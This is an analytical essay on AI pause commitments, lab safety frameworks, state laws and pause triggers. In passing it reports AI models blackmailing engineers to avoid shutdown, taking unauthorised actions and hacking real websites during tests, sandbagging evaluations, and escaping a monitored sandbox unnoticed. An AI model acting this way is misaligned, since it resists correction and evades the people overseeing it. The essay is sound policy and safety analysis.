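Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains promises to delay that apply in three situations. The promises are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to get there, until and unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
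| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a "highly capable" frontier model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces its priority risks significantly more than its own does, and could adopt it at similar or lower effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

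A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. None of the promises to delay applies to a less capable model, however dangerous it may be in other ways.

The appendix also leaves out the most worrying case, in which several companies are close to building highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then not clearly be in the lead, and not all its competitors would have strong safety measures, so its promise to delay would not apply. It did write that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". The promise has the same weakness as Anthropic's June offer, since one holdout is enough to release the company from it.

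Lack of evidence has the same effect, because if Anthropic can't tell how safe a rival's unreleased models are, it doesn't have the "strong evidence" that would oblige it to match that rival. Anthropic says it will often have to use its judgement because it won't know enough to tell whether a situation applies.

The new policy was tested in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors in a filing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of that filing. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research. Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

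The 2023 policy would have required a company to pause if it had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to proceed with its plans for logging, security research and alignment assessments. It's not clear that the promises to delay applied at all. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold, so it may not have had a "highly capable" model yet. Even if it was about to build one, the promises would have applied only if it also had clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else would not soon do the same.

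METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) put the delay at six weeks. Anthropic deserves credit for delaying the model when its policy did not obviously require it, but this also means the policy gives little guidance on when Anthropic would do so again.

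### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics of version 3.0 had understood Anthropic's policy as a simple rule that the company would stop if the danger passed a certain point. Some said that Anthropic employees had described it to them that way, and that people had made career decisions because of it.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. But he denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main goal. He had hoped that frameworks would push companies to build safeguards, and that governments would then turn the best practices into law. By 2026 he saw little political support for strict regulation, and thought that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. He also thinks people should have expected the first version of a new kind of policy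 to change fundamentally.

Critics answer that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance. A rigid rule might force a company into a damaging pause that helps nobody. That is a real danger, but the same rigidity makes a commitment valuable to outsiders, who otherwise have to trust the company's judgement at the time.

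Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty to a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. Amodei's outline of a federal law in November partly addresses that complaint.

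Anthropic's decision to drop the pause looks like a broken promise in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic had described the policy, in its own text, as a public commitment. The exit clause is a weaker defence than it seems, because Anthropic never used it. When it dropped the pause, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Perhaps it was more honest to make the change early than to wait for a crisis. Still, Anthropic withdrew this promise before it ever had to pause, which matters to anyone relying on its newer ones.

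Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. This partly happened, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei still defends the idea, and says other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when new recruits tell them they joined Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

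### What the other developers have promised

Several of the other frameworks contained plainer promises to stop, at least in the versions that the companies published in 2025.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Full recursive self-improvement counts as Critical, and OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards that would be adequate. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, and it is stronger than any in Anthropic's current policy.

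But OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is better than nothing, but if the other developer's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could still weaken its own almost as far.

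In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or further development on hold, or add other measures to keep the model from crossing the dangerous level without protection. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's exception, which has conditions attached, this one is so general that it could cover almost any departure from the protocols.

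Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model at its "critical" risk level if it could not reduce the risk, and to withhold release of one at its "high" level. A model is critical only if it would *uniquely* enable someone to bring about one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival already sells a model that can do the same, Meta's model arguably doesn't meet that definition, and Meta could continue developing it without invoking any exception.

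Microsoft's promise, from the same month, was the simplest. If it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until its methods improved enough to do so. Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time, so this was probably an easier promise for it to make than for a company whose whole business was training models.

xAI, now part of SpaceX and known as SpaceXAI, took a more numerical approach in August 2025. It tied deployment to test scores, such as answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information about weapons, and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty. A numerical limit has the advantage that outsiders can tell whether the company has met it. These limits apply to releasing a model, however, and half the time is a strange place to draw the line on lying.

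Most of these companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The promise makes no exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic might answer that each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, which is true but is also the main weakness of the commitments.

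In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment would reduce the pressure to race, but it would not pause development, because the leading project would continue with OpenAI's help. OpenAI would also have to declare that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, which no company is likely to be eager to do.

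### What state law adds

Three American states have made the once-voluntary frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but they must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

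None of the three orders a developer to pause. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

A state could in principle enforce a pause that a company had written into its own framework, because a developer that promised to stop at a certain threshold and then kept training would be breaking the law. But the developer can revise the framework first, and in California it then has to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. These laws may even discourage strong promises, because a company that promises less is at less risk of violating them. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for rewriting its framework.

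It is also uncertain how much of Anthropic's policy the states could enforce. The company meets its obligations under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A regulator trying to enforce Anthropic's promises about competitors might first have to show that those promises were part of the compliance framework.

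The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a stopping rule. A company that signs it agrees to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the most serious risks acceptable. Here too, the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

### How the frameworks compare with the 2026 offers

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic's June offer to pause | Anthropic's November measures | OpenAI's November proposal |
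|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases | Anthropic decides whether to join; who would run the pause is unsettled | Anthropic | Developers, through shared standards that do not exist yet |
| What binds | A voluntary policy that the board can change | Nothing yet; Anthropic stated an expectation | Anthropic's word, until it formalises the measures | Nothing yet |
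| What is measured | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and the pace of AI progress | Whether other developers have stopped | Days since training ended, and progress on safety by January | How far AI surpasses people, and whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Who checks | Anthropic's staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Verification systems that nobody has built | Embedded evaluators could | Embedded evaluators could, once OpenAI has them |

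Unlike the pause Anthropic has offered, its framework is already in place. It has named officers, publication dates and a channel for employees to report violations. Roughly once a year, a third party must review whether the company followed the main procedures. The reviewer looks only at procedure, so it could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether Anthropic should have trained the model.

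Outside reviewers judge the substance of the Risk Reports. The policy requires a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to assess its conclusions. METR's review shows that Anthropic will also allow some checking before the policy requires it. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can disagree publicly, but they have no veto. Embedded evaluators, who have begun work at Anthropic since September, would see more of what happens between reports, but they have no veto either.

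Most of the frameworks cover whether a particular model is safe enough to train or release, but not how soon the next one can follow. The threshold for automated AI research is a partial exception because it measures the pace of progress, but when Anthropic met it in November, the policy did not require the company to slow down. The 2026 offers do address pace, and Amodei's speed limit would apply even to a model that had passed every test.

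Anthropic has not yet added its new 14-day waiting period to its safety framework. Version 3.4, which does not include the wait, was still the current policy two days after Amodei announced it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a roadmap published on 19 October that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027.

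## What would the extra time be for?

Slowing down is only worthwhile if someone uses the extra time well. Amodei made this point about the 2023 proposals, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there was no good answer then, but that there is one now.

### Amodei's argument

In his September essay, Amodei starts from his view that 2023's models were too weak to be worth studying. That view assumes that lessons from weak models don't carry over to much stronger ones.

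Amodei then argues that today's models are different, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Studying them helps only if the lessons carry over to stronger models. He can consistently hold both views if the faults that matter, such as deception, had to appear before anyone could study them, which is plausible. But a sceptic could apply his comparison with bacteria to today's models too, since a superintelligence might differ from them as much as they differ from GPT-4.

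He concludes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. This assumes that alignment research is limited by time rather than ideas, that a year or two is roughly enough, and that companies would use the time for safety. It also assumes that the risk can be changed. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and said that the right choices could make the risks very small.

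### What today's models have taught researchers

Anthropic's research on blackmail is a good example of what he has in mind. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. The cause was unclear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act. They think Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

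The team first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The team then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

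Training on near-copies of the test was inefficient and, worse, could hide a fault without fixing it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A developer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake and think it had fixed the fault.

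Nobody could have done this research on the models of 2023, so it supports Amodei's claim that today's models are worth studying. The explanation was published about a year after the problem was reported. Over roughly the same period, the length of task that Anthropic's models could handle rose eightfold, by the company's own figures.

Developers can also find a fault without fixing it. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in the safety reports that accompany its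 models.

There is also evidence that the remedies don't carry over well to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI reports a similarly disappointing result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Before the final stages of a model's training, its researchers trained the model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories of admirable AIs. These cut the blackmail rate from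 65% to 19%, and in their experiments the benefits of such documents survived later training. The approach's success may depend on the model or on the quality of the documents, and finding out is the kind of work that takes months.

### Models are getting harder to monitor

Researchers can learn from a model only if they can tell what it is doing. AISI calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to monitor a model is to have a second AI read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. The institute had predicted something like this in May, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,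 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

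AISI got the 45% figure by testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The figure excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

If each generation of models is harder to read than the last, researchers will learn most from a year spent with models whose reasoning they can still follow. This may be a better argument for slowing down soon than the one Amodei gives. Researchers could also use the year to build replacements for reading models' reasoning. Lindsey says his team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.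 A delay of a year or two would cover most projects of that length.

### Can safety research keep up?

AI now speeds up some safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on a smaller model and used the scores to improve the method. Its best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test Claude had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse. Giving Claude the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

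Another piece of safety work finished early. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could match the combined participants in its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It had only moderate confidence of doing this by 1 January 2027, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October.

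In both cases, the researchers could measure their success with a score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where people with flawed judgement could miss an automated researcher's errors. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". So safety research can probably keep up where progress is easy to measure. A slowdown would matter most for the rest, which still depends on slow, careful human thought.

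### How much is a year worth?

METR estimated in November that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can handle, double every 3.6 months. On this trend, a 12-month delay would hold back about a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings). If today's best model could handle tasks that take a skilled person one working day, then without the delay its successors could handle two-week tasks a year from now. With the delay, researchers would have a year to study models at the one-day level before stronger ones arrived.

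The calculation doesn't show that the delay would make AI ten times safer, because time horizons don't measure how dangerous a model is. The trend could also change, and the calculation leaves out how much safety research gets done in the year. The delay pushes the tenfold rise back a year, so if nobody learns anything in that time, the delay will only have postponed the problem.

Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Nobody can measure how far away a solution is, and if Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger said in September, it is hard to see what an estimate of one or two years would be based on. Amodei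 claims only that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk, which is easier to believe than that it would solve the problem.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

Amodei's 2023 case against a pause could also apply to slowing down in 2026. If the worst faults appear only in more capable models, researchers may have to wait for those models before they can do the most important work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, today's models may not yet show those faults.

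A developer could race ahead now and pause later. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) argues that this is Anthropic's real plan. The company would build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over its rivals to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which is too short for much research.

Pacing avoids some of this difficulty, because stronger models still arrive and researchers have more time with each one. Researchers also have plenty left to do on today's models, as Anthropic's two known but unfixed faults show. The objection is stronger against a long halt at one level of capability, where researchers could eventually run out of things to learn.

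### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

During a pause on training, companies can keep making chips and building data centres, and researchers can keep looking for better training methods. When the pause ends, developers could use all the new chips and ideas at once, and capabilities could leap forward. This would waste much of the time gained and skip the intermediate models that safety researchers most want to study.

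The AI Futures Project has modelled a small version of this problem. Lifland reports that delaying pre-training by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are median results from a speculative model with very wide uncertainty, but it makes sense that slowing the research itself would have a larger effect than delaying pre-training alone.

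So this is a good objection to a pause that covers only large training runs, and the 12-month delay in the example above could require much more than a 12-month pause on training. Lifland's preferred remedy is to cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. Even if progress caught up completely after a pause, the models would probably be no more capable than they would have been without one, and researchers would still have had the extra time. The leap would be the main new danger, and developers could reduce it by bringing the extra computing power into use gradually.

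### What would a delay cost?

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later. If AI does save lives on that scale, a year's delay would mean that many people die who would otherwise have lived.

Supporters of pacing reply that they want these benefits too. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, as saying that almost everyone who signed the employees' petition wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but objects to superintelligence in 2027. Hospitals and laboratories could go on using existing models, and improved ones would still arrive. Pacing would delay the benefits that only the most advanced models can provide.

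Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose AI would bring 50 years of great benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A one-year delay then gives up about 2% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will reject that trade, but someone who puts it at 10% or more may readily accept it. The calculation also treats everyone's benefits as interchangeable, even though a patient with one year to live could miss them entirely because of the delay.

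### Is the danger overstated?

In a reply to Anthropic's June essay, the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that works on digital policy, pointed out that humans had not gone extinct in the three years since the Future of Life Institute's letter. It added that predictions of mass unemployment had not come true either, with the American unemployment rate at 4.3%. IGP has also published research disputing that recursive self-improvement in software would produce an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

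Humanity's survival since 2023 is weak evidence against Amodei's worry, because he agrees that the models of 2023 were not very dangerous and is worried about models that don't exist yet. IGP also wrote before the Hugging Face incident, though the incident doesn't settle the dispute about self-improvement. AI could do serious damage without becoming all-powerful, and risks well short of extinction can justify a moderate slowdown.

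IGP also argues that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide, and that treating AI as a weapon gives national security agencies more power over people and businesses. It cites the American government's decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption out of civilian hands. This is a real drawback even if AI is also dangerous, and a stricter pause would make it worse.

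### Time for society and law

Amodei also wants the extra time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI. This argument doesn't depend on whether another year would help alignment research. Even perfectly aligned models could put people out of work or help a government oppress its citizens, and somebody would have to decide how to respond.

In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that within four years AI has gone from struggling with single lines of code to producing most of the software at the big AI developers. New York's legislature passed its AI safety law in 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. On METR's trend, the length of task that models can handle rises more than tenfold between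 those dates. At New York's pace, a year or two of delay might give a government time for about one law.

Some preparations need money and organisation more than legislation. The economics blog Noahpinion mentions better security around biological laboratories, which would help against misuse of AI whether or not anyone solves alignment. Laboratories can start on that without waiting for a more capable model.

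Governments would still have to want to use the time. IGP learned this when it tried to promote a neutral international organisation that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It says the obstacle was always getting rival states to commit to a plan, rather than working out what to do.

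## What would start a pause, and what would end it?

Rivals can't commit to a pause until they know its terms. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also has to specify which work stops. Anthropic's offer left these terms open, but its safety policy tries to define one trigger in detail.

### A failed test

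The most obvious trigger is a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model that does well on such a test is said to "fail" it. Evaluators can count how many questions the model answers correctly, or compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

The result of an evaluation depends partly on how hard the evaluators try. A model may do badly until somebody gives it better tools or extra training, and a company that would have to pause if the model did well has little reason to provide either. Anthropic's original policy set some specific rules in advance. Evaluators had to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and to leave a sixfold buffer before a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would make, because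 it had found that specific methods could go out of date. But it is much harder for outsiders to check whether evaluators tried hard enough than to check a number.

A model could also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. And once models pass nearly all of a test, it can't measure further improvement. Webull carried a report that this had begun to happen to Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability.

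Since October 2024, Anthropic has relied less on fixed tests and more on arguments that a model is safe. This makes a dangerous model less likely to get through because a test was too easy, but it gives more discretion to whoever judges the argument. Rivals would probably want at least some fixed tests in a pause agreement, since an argument that satisfies one company may not satisfy another.

### A serious incident

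An incident is harder to dispute than a test score because it has already happened. The parties would still have to define a "serious" incident. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met a definition based on unauthorised access to another company's systems, but not one based on financial losses, because it did little damage.

For an incident to trigger a pause, somebody also has to notice it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If reporting an incident would halt work at every frontier company, staff would also have a strong reason to classify it as minor.

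An incident trigger can start a pause only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable if dangerous faults cause small accidents before large ones, as they did in July, but nobody can be sure they always will.

### A ceiling on computing power

Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, based on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A limit on computing power can therefore stop a dangerous model from being built, whereas evaluators can only test a model that already exists.

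A ceiling on computing power is a weak limit because computing power is a poor measure of ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the ceiling will match one that would have needed three times as much computing power a year earlier, or nine times as much two years earlier. A company could also keep the main run below the ceiling and then improve the model with further training, or let it do more calculation each time it answers a question.

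One remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements to the later stages of training. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a developer reaches a fourfold rise in about seven and a half months. But companies keep their algorithms secret, so effective compute would be much harder for outsiders to check than a count of chips and hours.

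### A jump in the pace of progress

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic tries to define a dangerous acceleration in AI progress through its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to advance as much in one year as it normally would in two.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, giving an effective scale-up of 9 times (3 × 3). A developer doubles that rate only if it achieves two such years of growth in one, a scale-up of 81 times (9 × 9). Because growth compounds, an 18-fold scale-up in a year is only about 1.3 times the original rate.

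If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency improves ninefold in a year while computing power still triples. The combined scale-up is 27-fold, or three threefold steps, compared with two in a normal year. The developer is then moving at 1.5 times its baseline rate, which is below the threshold.

| Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Effective scale-up in a year | Rate compared with baseline |
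|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2 |
| 27 times | 3 times | 81 times | 2 |

This threshold is demanding if computing power grows as usual, because algorithmic progress then has to go three times as fast before the overall rate doubles. But a developer can also reach 81 times by buying an enormous number of chips, without any faster research, as in the last row.

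Anthropic rules out that case with a further condition. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that the same trend would speed up progress even more. "Plausible" is a low standard, but it probably has to be, because nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI.

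Setting the baseline also takes some judgement. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

In July Anthropic settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose the easy improvements have run out, so that progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress looks normal, and under version 3.4 the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the slowdown could go on cancelling out the help from AI, in which case progress would never take off. This is a sensible way to look for a runaway acceleration, but AI could take over most of the research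 without setting off the trigger.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to the baseline in Anthropic's example, that range would mean a scale-up of 17 to 729 times in a year. The threshold of 81 times is well inside this range, so even an evaluator with months of access to internal data could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

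The threshold is also meant to come early. According to the August risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the most acute danger is an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, that is between three and ten and a half years of progress in one year.

### Replacing the researchers

A developer can also meet Anthropic's threshold without any measured acceleration if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines competitive as up to five times the cost of the staff. If the researchers cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify. The allowance makes sense because the price of running a given model tends to fall, and a company might pay more to get the work done much faster.

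Anthropic has a relevant test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. It leaves out problems that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could reliably handle. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, which Anthropic has kept for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its researchers. A model with that score might still be unable to replace them, since researchers also decide which problems are worth solving.

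Different measures can give different estimates of how much a model has improved. On CoBench, Model 2 was 12.5 percentage points ahead of Mythos 5, Anthropic's best released model at the time. On the company's general index of capabilities, it was ahead by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understates the gain. If an agreement lets each company choose its own measure, that choice can determine whether a model counts as a jump in capabilities.

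In its July safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model did not cross the threshold. In September, it judged that Claude Fable 5.1's effect on internal research was in line with current trends. If METR is right that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a pause triggered by Anthropic's own announcement in November would have started almost four months late.

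Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but still below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But a rival can't base its plans on another company's good judgement, so an agreement would need a rule against moving a threshold just as a company is about to cross it.

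### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which one company's failed test would stop work at the others too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. A longer paper by Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), sets out the steps:

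1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They stop developing and deploying their own similar models, and hold back related research too.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and the developers put safety precautions in place.
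5. Each developer resumes only when it reaches set safety thresholds.

Suppose Google finds that a new model can design a dangerous pathogen. Google stops, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic if they have similar models. Google then has less to lose by being honest about what it found, because these rivals can't use the time to overtake it. But a company further behind might not have a similar model, and could keep working until it caught up.

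Much therefore depends on how "similar" is defined. Two models can have comparable test scores but very different training, or share a training method but differ greatly in size. A narrow definition would let a rival argue that its model is different, while a broad one could stop work on harmless products because another developer's model failed a test.

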